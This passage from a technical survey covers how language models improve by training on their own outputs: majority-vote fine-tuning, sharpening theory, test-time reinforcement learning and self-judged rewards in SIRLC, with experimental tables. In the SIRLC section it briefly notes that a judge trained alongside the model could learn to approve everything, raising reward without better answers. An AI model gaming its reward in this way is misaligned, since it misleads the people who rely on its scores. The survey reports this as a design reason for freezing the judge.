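A second round would add nothing in the three-question example. The trained model's chains for each question all reach the same answer, so the filter removes none of them, and the model trains on the chains it already produces.

Real training approaches this state gradually. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyzed reinforcement learning in which each chain earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes rewarded chains more likely, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model close to its previous version. If the majority answer currently has probability $p$, the best next model under this objective gives it probability

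$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, two updates on question C would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.73 and then 0.88, and lower that of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.16 and then 0.07. An actual training step changes the probabilities by less. He and colleagues proved that $p$ still converges to 1, provided that every step raises $p$ and the majority answer never changes. In the limit, the model writes only chains that reach the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before. Perfect fine-tuning on the filtered chains would produce the same model in one round. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, in which the most probable answer comes to dominate whether or not it is correct.

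This proof depends mainly on the assumption that the winning answer never changes. That is plausible when a model trains on one question alone. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 25 math problems, using a reward for confident output instead of a vote. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong, and in three it changed whether the greedy answer was correct. When the training set has thousands of questions, though, training on one question can change the winning answer to another.

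### What copying the vote leaves unexplained

On GSM8K, PaLM's single-chain accuracy after training, 73.5%, was just short of its voted accuracy before training, 74.4%. Copying the vote predicts roughly this.

PaLM's single-answer accuracy after training (73.5%) nearly matched its voted accuracy before training (74.4%), but this doesn't show that it learned to copy its votes. If it had copied them perfectly, voting again would have added nothing, yet it added 8.6 points. The copying was therefore incomplete, and something else must have made up the difference. Voted accuracy also rose to 82.1%, so the majority answer was wrong on 17.9% of the test questions, down from 25.6% before training. At least 30% of the wrong majorities therefore became right, which couldn't happen if the model only copied its old vote on each question.

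The fixed-point argument doesn't rule out more accurate majority votes on the test questions, because PaLM never trained on them. For a training question like C, 16 wrong chains pushed the model toward the wrong answer, but the training set had no such chains for a similar test question. If training on other questions raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowered that of the wrong one from 0.5 to 0.35, the majority vote would switch to the correct answer.

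Huang and colleagues sampled the trained model's answers for the majority vote at a higher temperature than the original model's. Varying the temperature changed the score by only two or three points, so it can explain only part of the 7.7-point rise.

**Task format.** A fine-tuned model can score higher than its own filtered training data by learning to write answers in the form a benchmark requires. Song and colleagues warn about this effect, which was the only way they saw a model beat its filtered data. PaLM could have gained somewhat this way, since chains that exceeded the 256-token limit or omitted "The answer is" were presumably marked wrong. Training on answers alone, with no reasoning to imitate, still raised single-chain accuracy by 5 points.

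Better formatting explains a gain in single-chain accuracy more easily than a gain in voted accuracy. If a random fifth of the chains for a question give no readable answer, the vote among the rest will usually have the same winner. Better formatting could raise voted accuracy substantially only if these failures were concentrated on certain questions, such as long problems that hit the token limit.

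**Transfer between questions** is probably the largest part of the explanation. All questions share one set of parameters, so training on one changes the model's behavior on the others. PaLM also improved on datasets it hadn't trained on, which shows that some of the gain transferred. But Huang and colleagues tested only single reasoning chains on those datasets, so it's unclear whether the majority answers improved too. The best evidence that transfer can correct a wrong majority answer comes from later work on reinforcement learning.

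### How wrong labels can cancel out

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction of the summed gradients from a batch of questions. A question's gradient is the direction of parameter change that would most quickly make its rewarded chains more likely. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, more than 99% of the change in the model's output on a question came from the gradients of the other questions in the batch.

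A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. It does damage when many wrong labels push the parameters the same way. For $B$ vectors $v_i$ with root-mean-square length $s$ and average pairwise alignment $\bar\rho$,

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\right\|^2 = B s^2\left(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\right).$$

The length of the vectors' sum grows as $\sqrt{B}$ if they point in unrelated directions, where $\bar\rho$ is zero, but eventually grows as $B$ if they share a direction. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradients from reference answers had an alignment of about 0.02 on questions where the majority was right. The errors from wrong majority labels had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as with random rewards. With more than about 50 questions in a batch, the shared direction dominates and the errors mostly cancel.

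Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting the reference rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random did not change the direction of the expected update. They then flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct chains as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The cosine between the corrupted and true updates fell to 0.29, where 1 would mean the same direction. So a majority vote can be wrong fairly often without much harm if its mistakes are unrelated, but a misconception that affects many questions would do lasting damage.

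Training on majority votes can also correct the majority answer on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, 13 of these had a right one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, so training on other problems must have helped. Voted accuracy over all 500 problems rose modestly, from 74.7% to 77.2%, whereas training on reference answers raised it to 84.5%. Majority-vote training raised single-chain accuracy by almost 24 points, so most of its benefit still seems to come from learning to give the majority answer in a single chain.

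He and colleagues found a more extreme case of transfer. They trained a model on six problems, one at a time, with the confidence reward mostly going to wrong answers. Each time, the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. This is less surprising because the two test problems were ones the model had also learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly. The model was already inclined toward the correct answers, and training on almost anything that made it more confident may have been enough to produce them.

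Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the test questions without their answers, using majority-vote rewards. On a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single-chain accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its voted accuracy before training. In the earlier PaLM experiment, self-training raised voted accuracy above its original level on all six datasets, and single-chain accuracy above that same level on three. *TTRL* nevertheless describes the original voted accuracy as the limit of traditional self-training and cites the PaLM experiment as an example. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that voted accuracy kept rising during this kind of reinforcement learning when the model already suited the task, with little or no benefit elsewhere.

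Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to PaLM. They describe "lucky hits", where the majority label is wrong but a chain with a different wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, only 37% of the initial labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were scattered. On question C, only 20% of the rewards would be right. And fine-tuning uses only the winning chains, so when the label is wrong, every chain it keeps for that question is wrong too.

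Their other explanation is that the labels improve as the model does, because each new vote uses the current model. This could not have helped PaLM, since all its labels came from the original model. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that reference answers would give. They also warn that errors can build up when a model repeatedly revisits the same questions. PaLM trained on 320,000 samples from 7,500 GSM8K questions, or about 43 per question. Transfer is still the most plausible source of most of PaLM's gain in majority-vote accuracy, but this is an inference from smaller models and a different training method. Comparing PaLM's votes on each test question, and its number of unreadable answers, before and after training would settle much of the uncertainty about the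 source of the gain.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues built a mathematical theory from the idea that a model can hold information that is hard to extract. They start with a self-reward, which is any score a model can compute for its own responses without outside help. Sharpening means training the model to put more probability on the responses with the highest self-reward. For a majority vote, the self-reward of a chain is the total probability of all chains that end in the same answer. On question C, that is 0.5 for chains ending in the common wrong answer and 0.3 for chains ending in the correct one.

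Their theorems use a simpler self-reward, the log-probability of the whole response. This is easy to compute for a given response, but finding the response that maximizes it is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Greedy decoding can miss that response because the most probable first token may not begin the most probable full response. A model can therefore already contain a better response than it normally gives, and needs no new information to produce it.

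Huang, Block and colleagues call a trained model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it puts at least $1-\delta$ of its probability on the original model's most probable responses, for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The cost of getting there depends on how often the original model produces those responses. They measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

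where $\pi$ is the original model and $y^*(x)$ is its most probable response to prompt $x$. Fine-tuning on the most probable of several sampled responses then needs a total number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

ignoring some logarithmic factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. For a fixed $\delta$, no method that samples a preset number of responses per prompt can do much better in the worst case. A variant that adjusts the number to each prompt can, because its cost grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

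If the responses in the three-question example are just the final answers, the coefficient is the average of 1/0.6, 1/0.4 and 1/0.5, or about 2.1, so the winning answers are easy to find. For full reasoning chains, the coefficient can grow exponentially with length because any particular chain is so improbable. Huang, Block and colleagues also give a version of the theory that allows for nearly optimal responses and needs much less coverage.

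The fine-tuning theorem also assumes that the model can represent the distribution of the selected responses. The basic result for reinforcement learning has further conditions, including that the most probable response is more probable than every other by some minimum factor. None of these conditions concerns whether responses are correct, so a model that always gives the common wrong answer to C can be perfectly sharpened.

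Only experiments can therefore show whether sharpening improves accuracy. Huang, Block and colleagues fine-tuned a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on the most probable of 50 responses to each question. This raised accuracy over the original model's greedy decoding by a relative 19% on MATH, a set of harder math problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they are somewhat optimistic. When they selected among responses without training, majority voting generally helped more than choosing the most probable response, which sometimes lowered accuracy by favoring short responses with too little reasoning.

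The theorems don't cover majority voting, and the paper's conclusion leaves richer self-rewards like this to future work. More importantly for PaLM, sharpening always targets the original model's own best response, so the theory can describe how a single chain becomes as accurate as the vote, but not how the vote itself becomes more accurate.

### Denoising and forgetting

The linear-regression analysis by Wu and colleagues, in which each round of self-training removes noise but also some signal, does allow a model to do better than the one that labelled its data. In their simplest case, the inputs vary with strength $s$ in one direction and strength 1 in all the others, and the true signal, of size $r^2$, lies along the strong direction. If there are $1+\tau$ times as many parameters as training examples, each fit keeps only a fraction $\kappa = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal. After the initial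 fit and $t$ rounds of self-training, lost signal contributes an error of

$$(1-\kappa^{t+1})^2\, s\, r^2,$$

which grows with every round. The error from noise shrinks by a factor of $1+\tau$ each round, apart from a small amount that each new fit adds.

With $s = 25$, $\tau = 1$, and a signal size and initial noise variance of 1, the error from noise falls from 1.04 before self-training to 0.31 after two rounds and 0.12 after four. The error from lost signal rises from 0.04 to 0.31 and then 0.79. The total error is therefore 1.07 at the start, 0.62 after two rounds and 0.91 after four, so the first two rounds help and the next two undo much of the gain. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, signal and noise would fade at the same rate, and the total error would not dip like this.

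The improvement arises much as wrong labels cancel out in reinforcement learning. Unrelated errors fade, while a signal shared by many examples survives. This helps explain how PaLM's votes could improve on test questions. But the proof requires new, independent, normally distributed inputs in every round, more parameters than examples, and random noise with mean zero in the first set of labels. PaLM's wrong majorities weren't this kind of noise. On a question like C, the model keeps making the same mistake, and the theory doesn't cover such errors.

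Wu and colleagues leave filtered labels, reused data and nonlinear models to future theoretical work. They did run the procedure on a nonlinear model, a ResNet-50 image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs. The error again fell and then rose with moderate label noise, and it kept falling for longer when there was more noise.

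## The same method on smaller models

PaLM had 540 billion parameters, and few organisations could train a model of that size in 2022, so the method would be far more useful if it also worked on smaller models. The early tests on smaller models mostly went badly, but those models also started with much lower accuracy than PaLM, so it's hard to tell whether size itself was the problem.

### UL2

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues applied the method to UL2, a public Google model with 20 billion parameters. They sampled 40 reasoning chains per training question at temperature 0.5, and fine-tuned for 10,000 steps as they had with PaLM. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

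| | GSM8K | DROP | ARC-c | OpenBookQA | ANLI-A2 | ANLI-A3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chain | 5.4 → 6.1 | 11.1 → 11.4 | 49.9 → 50.9 | 53.6 → 53.8 | 35.9 → 35.4 | 33.8 → 34.4 |
| Majority vote | 6.4 → 7.9 | 16.8 → 18.1 | 54.9 → 54.7 | 54.0 → 55.2 | 37.4 → 38.1 | 36.8 → 37.4 |

Ten of the twelve figures rose, but none by more than 1.5 points, and two fell slightly. On GSM8K, 1.5 points is about 20 test problems, which could be chance. Huang and colleagues also scored GSM8K after correcting the equations in the chains. This reduced the gain in voted accuracy to 0.3 points but increased the single-chain gain from 0.7 to 1.5, so neither gain looks very stable.

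Huang and colleagues attributed the small gains to UL2's size. In their view, the method draws on reasoning already implicit in a model, and larger models can hold more of it. But UL2 also differs from PaLM in architecture and training data, and it started at 5.4% on GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for PaLM. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, more than 90% of UL2's majority answers on GSM8K were wrong. On ANLI, which has three possible answers, its single-chain accuracy was within three percentage points of random guessing.

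Low accuracy explains the GSM8K result fairly well, because voting beat a single chain by only one point, which left almost nothing to learn. It explains the ARC-c result less well. The majority answer there was right more than half the time, on questions that mostly have four options, and voting beat a single chain by 5.0 points, yet training raised single-chain accuracy by only 1.0 point. Averaged over the six datasets, voting beat a single chain by 2.8 points for UL2 and 6.8 for PaLM, while training raised single-chain accuracy by 0.4 points for UL2 and 7.6 for PaLM. So UL2 had less to learn from its votes, and it also learned a smaller share of it. Its size may be the reason, but so may the training settings, since Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps as for PaLM.

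### LLaMA-7B

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, tested a version of the method on LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. This version served as a baseline for their own method, in which larger models help a small one correct its mistakes. They used four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

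LLaMA-7B did poorly on these tasks without fine-tuning, so Yu and colleagues first trained it on correct step-by-step solutions. They used scripts to produce the solutions for arithmetic and word sorting, and Codex, a much larger OpenAI model, for the other two tasks. They then had the tuned model generate its own solutions and trained it on a selection of them.

Yu and colleagues divided each task's questions by difficulty. They trained only on the easier "seen" questions and tested whether the skill carried over to the harder "unseen" ones. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the tuned model's accuracy and the second is its accuracy after training on its own solutions.

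| Task | Seen questions | Unseen questions | Seen | Unseen | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multistep arithmetic | 3–4 numbers, shallow brackets | More numbers or deeper brackets | 39.75 → 10.83 | 1.48 → 0.00 | 16.78 → 4.33 |
| Word sorting | 2–7 words | 8–16 words | 73.49 → 67.72 | 5.82 → 5.56 | 28.50 → 26.83 |
| Date understanding | 1–2 steps | 3 or more steps | 33.35 → 14.55 | 21.21 → 9.09 | 29.87 → 12.99 |
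| Logical deduction | 3 or 5 options | 7 options | 62.69 → 61.11 | 8.67 → 20.00 | 45.78 → 48.10 |

Accuracy on the seen questions fell on all four tasks after self-training. Yu and colleagues observed that self-training roughly matched the tuned model only where that model was already strong on the training questions. Consistent with this, accuracy fell by 6 points on word sorting and 2 on logical deduction, where the tuned model had answered more than 60% of the seen questions correctly, but by 29 and 19 points on the two tasks where it started at 40% or below. The model had 7 billion parameters in every case, so size can't explain the differences between tasks.

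Total accuracy rose only on logical deduction, and that rise is weak evidence of improvement. It came entirely from the seven-option questions, where the tuned model had scored 8.67%, below the 14% expected from guessing. Judging by the totals, there were only about 50 of these questions, so the rise amounts to about six more correct answers.

A bigger problem with treating this as a test of majority-vote fine-tuning is that Yu and colleagues kept the solutions that reached the *correct* answer, whether or not it was the majority answer. They did this to make the comparison fair, because their other baselines had access to the correct answers. The model got worse even though every solution it trained on ended in the right answer, so the losses can't have been caused by wrong majorities, which can fill a training set with confident mistakes.

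Several features of the setup could be responsible. Yu and colleagues sampled the training solutions at temperature 1.2, compared with 0.7 for PaLM's training chains. The higher temperature probably produced more solutions with faulty steps that reached the right answer by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions. The training sets were also small, with 191 to 550 questions per task, and the filter removed every question the model never solved. Some of the training samples contained only the answer. If these samples led the model to skip steps at test time, its accuracy on multistep arithmetic would fall sharply. Yu and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately.

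Filtering by correct answers doesn't always harm small models. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) reports that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from 41.9% to 57.6% through repeated training on its own correct solutions. The LLaMA-7B result may therefore have more to do with that experiment's setup than with model size.

### Training small models on PaLM's chains

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, but they used the majority-voted chains from the 540-billion-parameter model. The table gives single-chain accuracy on GSM8K.

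| Model trained on the 540B model's chains | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM-8B | 5.0 | 33.4 | 28.4 |
| PaLM-62B | 29.7 | 57.4 | 27.7 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 73.5 | 17.0 |

After training, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 62-billion-parameter one, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model slightly beat the original 540-billion-parameter one. These gains are much larger than UL2's, but only the last row shows self-improvement. The first two show distillation, in which a weaker model is trained on a stronger model's outputs. PaLM-8B reached the right answer about once in 20 attempts, so it could hardly have produced this training set itself. The stronger model, whose majority answers were right about three times out of four, generated both the derivations and the votes that selected them.

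The experiment still helps explain what held back smaller models, because all three models learned from the same data. The two small models gained more than the large one, although they had more room to improve and finished well below it. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn a lot from voted chains if the chains are good. Cobbe and colleagues had reached only 20.6% by training a different 6-billion-parameter model on human-written solutions to the same training problems.

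A stronger teacher model doesn't always help. Yu and colleagues also trained the tuned LLaMA-7B on demonstrations in which a larger model, usually Codex, corrected its own wrong attempts. Total accuracy fell from 16.78% to 11.67% on multistep arithmetic and from 45.78% to 41.67% on logical deduction. They suggested that learning to fix Codex's errors didn't prepare LLaMA-7B to fix its own, because the two models make different kinds of mistakes. In a sample of wrong arithmetic solutions, both made many calculation errors, but Codex often mishandled signs or brackets, while LLaMA-7B often miscopied numbers from earlier steps.

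### Size or starting accuracy?

Huang and colleagues did not report training PaLM-8B or PaLM-62B on its own majority-voted reasoning. That would have been the natural test of the effect of model size, although starting accuracy would have varied with size. A better test would compare models whose size and starting accuracy don't rise together, and some later models make this possible.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B, on the same kind of correct solutions. It reached 32.00% on multistep arithmetic and 70.25% on logical deduction, compared with 16.78% and 45.78% for LLaMA-7B. So two models of the same size can start from very different accuracies. Yu and colleagues did not report training LLaMA-2 on its own solutions.

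*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority-vote fine-tuning did improve the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a model from 2024. The table compares Llama 3 with UL2 and PaLM on GSM8K.

| Model | Parameters | One chain, before | Vote, before | One chain, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
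| PaLM | 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 |

Llama 3 is the smallest of the three models, but it gained 12 points, while UL2 gained less than one. The comparison is rough because the prompts and filters differed between experiments, but the gains follow starting accuracy rather than size. In every row, a single chain after training is about as accurate as the majority vote was before training. Starting accuracy therefore seems to matter largely because it affects how much voting improves on a single chain. When a model is almost always wrong, voting improves its answers little, so training on those answers also helps little.

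Low accuracy can also limit training even when the labels are correct. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. They had each model judge its own solutions instead of taking a vote over answers. They also ran a control that used the correct answers.

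| Gemma 3 | Before | Best result with own judgement | With correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 53.6 |

The smallest model's 8.4% was its best result from four filter settings, and the other three lowered its accuracy. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on this task before filtering by its own judgements helps more than it hurts. Three models are too few to locate such a threshold, especially since the larger ones were also more accurate. In the more informative control, even filtering with the correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy by less than 5 points, compared with nearly 16 for the middle one. A weak model writes few correct solutions, so even a perfect filter has little to keep. The same shortage may have contributed to LLaMA-7B's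 losses.

A 30% accuracy threshold can't be a general rule, because Prasad and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model improved from 11.6% to 16.2% on a set of logic puzzles. The accuracy a model needs probably depends on the task, including how much the model's wrong answers vary.

Size may still have some effect of its own. Zuo and colleagues, who used majority votes as rewards in reinforcement learning on the test questions, tested two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models that started at almost the same accuracy. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model began at 33.8% and gained 14.7 points, while the 32-billion-parameter model began at 32.4% and gained 18.7, a modest advantage for more than four times the parameters. A very small model can still gain a lot, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its developers had specialised for mathematics went from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500.

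Starting accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how much a model will improve. Zuo and colleagues trained that smallest model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It began at 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on the hardest, but gained 45.4 points on the easiest and only 16.8 on the hardest. They attributed the difference to the model knowing too little to learn from the harder problems. Its responses to the easiest problems also shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. The model could probably solve many of these problems already but rambled or failed to finish with a readable answer, so its initial score understated its ability. Self-training can raise a low score of this kind much more than one caused by not knowing how to solve the problems.

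When He and colleagues trained models with majority-vote rewards, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became unstable sooner than a 1.7-billion one, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama did so about 40 steps before its 3-billion counterpart. They suggested that larger models fit the errors in the rewards more quickly. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no simple relation with size. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, a 4-billion Qwen3 model on 0.8% and a 7-billion Qwen2.5 model on 13.8%. These models come from different families and generations, which may matter more than their parameter counts.

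## The model's own judgement in place of the vote

A majority vote can't choose between summaries of a news article, because no two will be identical. In *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the vote by asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They reported gains in models far smaller than UL2, which had barely improved when trained on its own majority-voted answers.

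### How SIRLC works

Pang and colleagues' method, SIRLC, uses two copies of one model. The first copy answers an unlabelled question at temperature 1, writing a reasoning chain if the task needs one. The second copy stays frozen throughout training and evaluates the answer. For reasoning tasks, its prompt is "Is the answer to the question correct?", followed by the question and the answer. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. For summaries and translations, the prompt is an instruction to evaluate the text and "give me an evaluation score from 1 to 10", and this score becomes the reward.

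Pang and colleagues trained the first copy on these rewards for 6,000 steps per task. They used proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model, and added a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied outputs. They froze the judge to keep the reward stable. A judge that changed along with the model might also start approving everything, which would raise the reward without improving the answers.

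### Results on 12 reasoning tasks

Pang and colleagues used FLAN-T5, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions. They used the 780-million-parameter version for the main results and also tried versions with 80 and 250 million. The 12 tasks came from BIG-bench Hard and included counting objects, ordering objects from clues and tracking who holds what after a series of swaps. After training, average accuracy was 5.6 points higher than with greedy decoding from the original model.

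Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the gain at 5.9 points and added more comparisons in the conference version of *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*. The table gives averages of the accuracies on the 12 tasks.

| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Untrained, greedy decoding | 31.2 |
| Untrained, majority vote over 40 chains | 35.5 |
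| Untrained, own judgement picks one of 40 answers | 28.4 |
| Majority-vote fine-tuning | 27.4 |
| SIRLC | 37.1 |
| Same training with reference answers as the reward | 43.9 |

SIRLC achieved a little under half of the gain from reference answers. It beat the 40-chain vote by only 1.6 points on average, and the vote did better on five of the 12 tasks. However, the trained model needs one chain per question.

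Majority-vote fine-tuning made the model worse, with accuracy on object counting falling from 31.9% to 11.7%, but this was not a very good test of the method. The listed settings give three chains per question, compared with 32 in the PaLM experiment, and three chains may all end in different answers. The learning rate was also five times SIRLC's. Even a 40-chain vote scored only 24.0% on object counting, well below greedy decoding, so the votes would have been poor training data anyway. With the 80-million-parameter model, majority-vote fine-tuning did much better than SIRLC on one task, tracking three shuffled objects, where it raised accuracy from 2.4% to 29.6%, compared with 8.0% for SIRLC.

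That task has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. A model that scores 2.4% must usually be failing to name an option, and training can fix this without teaching it to track anything. The same problem affects some of the gains in the 780-million-parameter model. On the three-object task, SIRLC raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 33.6%, the same score as training on reference answers, so neither did better than guessing. On Web of Lies, which has yes-or-no questions, SIRLC raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.9%. Learning to finish with a readable answer could explain much of that. It can't explain all the gains, because accuracy on ordering five objects, where guessing scores 20%, rose from 28.4% to 34.6%.

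The gains were smaller on new tasks. After training on five tasks together, the model improved by an average of 0.8 points on five others. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, trained on eight tasks and got a gain of 1.6 points on five new ones. More than half of the total gain came from a single test of recognizing emotions. They also applied the method to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and reported a 15% improvement on GSM8K, so the method isn't limited to models that start out very weak.

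### Is judging easier than answering?

SIRLC is based on the premise that evaluating text is easier for a language model than writing it. Pang and colleagues tested this on CommonGen, in which a model must write a sentence using a given set of words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". People checked the sentences, and the model then judged whether each one met the requirement.

| FLAN-T5 | Acceptable sentences | Correct judgements |
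| --- | --- | --- |
| 780 million | 27 | 42 |
| 3 billion | 39 | 54 |
| 11 billion | 60 | 66 |

The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable, because a judgement has only two possible outcomes and can often be right by chance. Pang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that evaluation is easier than generation, because the second column is higher in every row. For the smallest model, a coin toss would be right 50% of the time and rejecting every sentence would be right 73% of the time, but the model's judgements were right only 42% of the time. Even if it accepted all 27 acceptable sentences in every hundred, it would also have accepted 58 of the 73 bad ones, so keeping only the sentences it approved would raise the acceptable share from 27% to 32% at best. Only the 11-billion-parameter model did better than always giving the same answer, by 6 points, and SIRLC's main results come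 from the 780-million-parameter model.

In a more relevant test, on the reasoning tasks, the model answered a question, judged whether its answer was correct, and answered again if it judged the answer wrong. In the 2023 version, this helped on 11 of the 12 tasks, but only by about 2 points on average, and accuracy over all 27 BIG-bench Hard tasks rose by 1.3 points, from 31.6% to 32.9%. In the 2024 version, the gain over the 27 tasks was 1.8 points, and accuracy fell on some of them. The model's judgements therefore seem to have contained some information about correctness, but not much.

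A small gain from answering again can still become a larger one through training. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, answering again after each rejection adds $p(1-p)(a-f)$ to the accuracy. If training continues until the model gives only answers the judge accepts, in their original proportions, it adds

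$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-f)}{pa+(1-p)f}.$$

The denominator is the share of answers that the judge accepts, so a strict judge gives training a larger advantage. For example, with $p=0.3$, $a=0.4$ and $f=0.3$, answering again adds 2.1 points and training adds 6.4. These inputs are invented, but they show that the two results in the 2023 version are compatible. Training can raise accuracy even if the judge is wrong most of the time, as long as it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If $a$ is smaller than $f$, training lowers accuracy.

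The best-of-40 result is harder to explain. By this calculation, picking an approved answer from 40 should help about as much as training does, yet it scored 28.4%, below greedy decoding. Sampled answers are often worse than greedy ones, and a yes-or-no judgement leaves many ties among 40 answers. But taking the most common answer among 40 samples scored 35.5%, so the model's judgement chose answers much less accurately than the vote. Training may have helped more with the same judge because the judge's mistakes on different questions partly canceled out, as wrong majority labels can, though Pang and colleagues did not test this.

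### The self-correction objection

In October 2023, five months after the SIRLC preprint, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that models can find their own reasoning mistakes, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy before the first review and after the second round. GPT-3.5 answered every question in the evaluation sets, and the other models answered 200 from each.

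| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

Earlier papers had reported large improvements from the same procedure. Huang, Chen and colleagues traced these to the use of reference answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonsenseQA when reference answers were used this way. Without them, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that Terry spends $75 on yogurt in 30 days, then reviewed the solution, reported a mistake that wasn't there, and gave a wrong total.

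The wording of the review prompt strongly affected accuracy. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell to 43.5% when prompted to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when prompted to verify whether the answer was correct. Part of the drop therefore came from wording that encouraged the model to find fault. However, none of the three prompts tested improved accuracy.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also directly compared judgement with voting. They tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. With nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2% and a vote over only three scored 82.5%. They concluded that debate had helped in earlier work because it made the copies agree, and that counting answers does this better.

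All of these are prompting experiments, so they don't show that training on a model's judgements fails. Pang and colleagues reply in the 2026 version that writing a useful critique can be as hard as solving the problem, whereas SIRLC needs only a yes or no. Their argument is partly convincing, because a judge can be good enough for filtering answers but not for revising them. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time, and its judge might accept 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge would reject 4.75 right ones and 2.5 wrong ones. If the model changed every rejected answer, its accuracy couldn't exceed 92.75%, even if it fixed all the wrong ones. But 97.3% of the accepted answers would be right, so they would make a better training set than the unfiltered answers. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% is consistent with a judge like this.

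The objection still applies to the judgement itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that models' basic problem is that they can't reliably tell whether their reasoning is correct, and SIRLC relies on that ability to produce its reward. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular model's judgements are good enough. Qi and colleagues' puzzle results suggest that the answer can differ even between two sizes of the same model.

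### Scoring the chain as well as the answer

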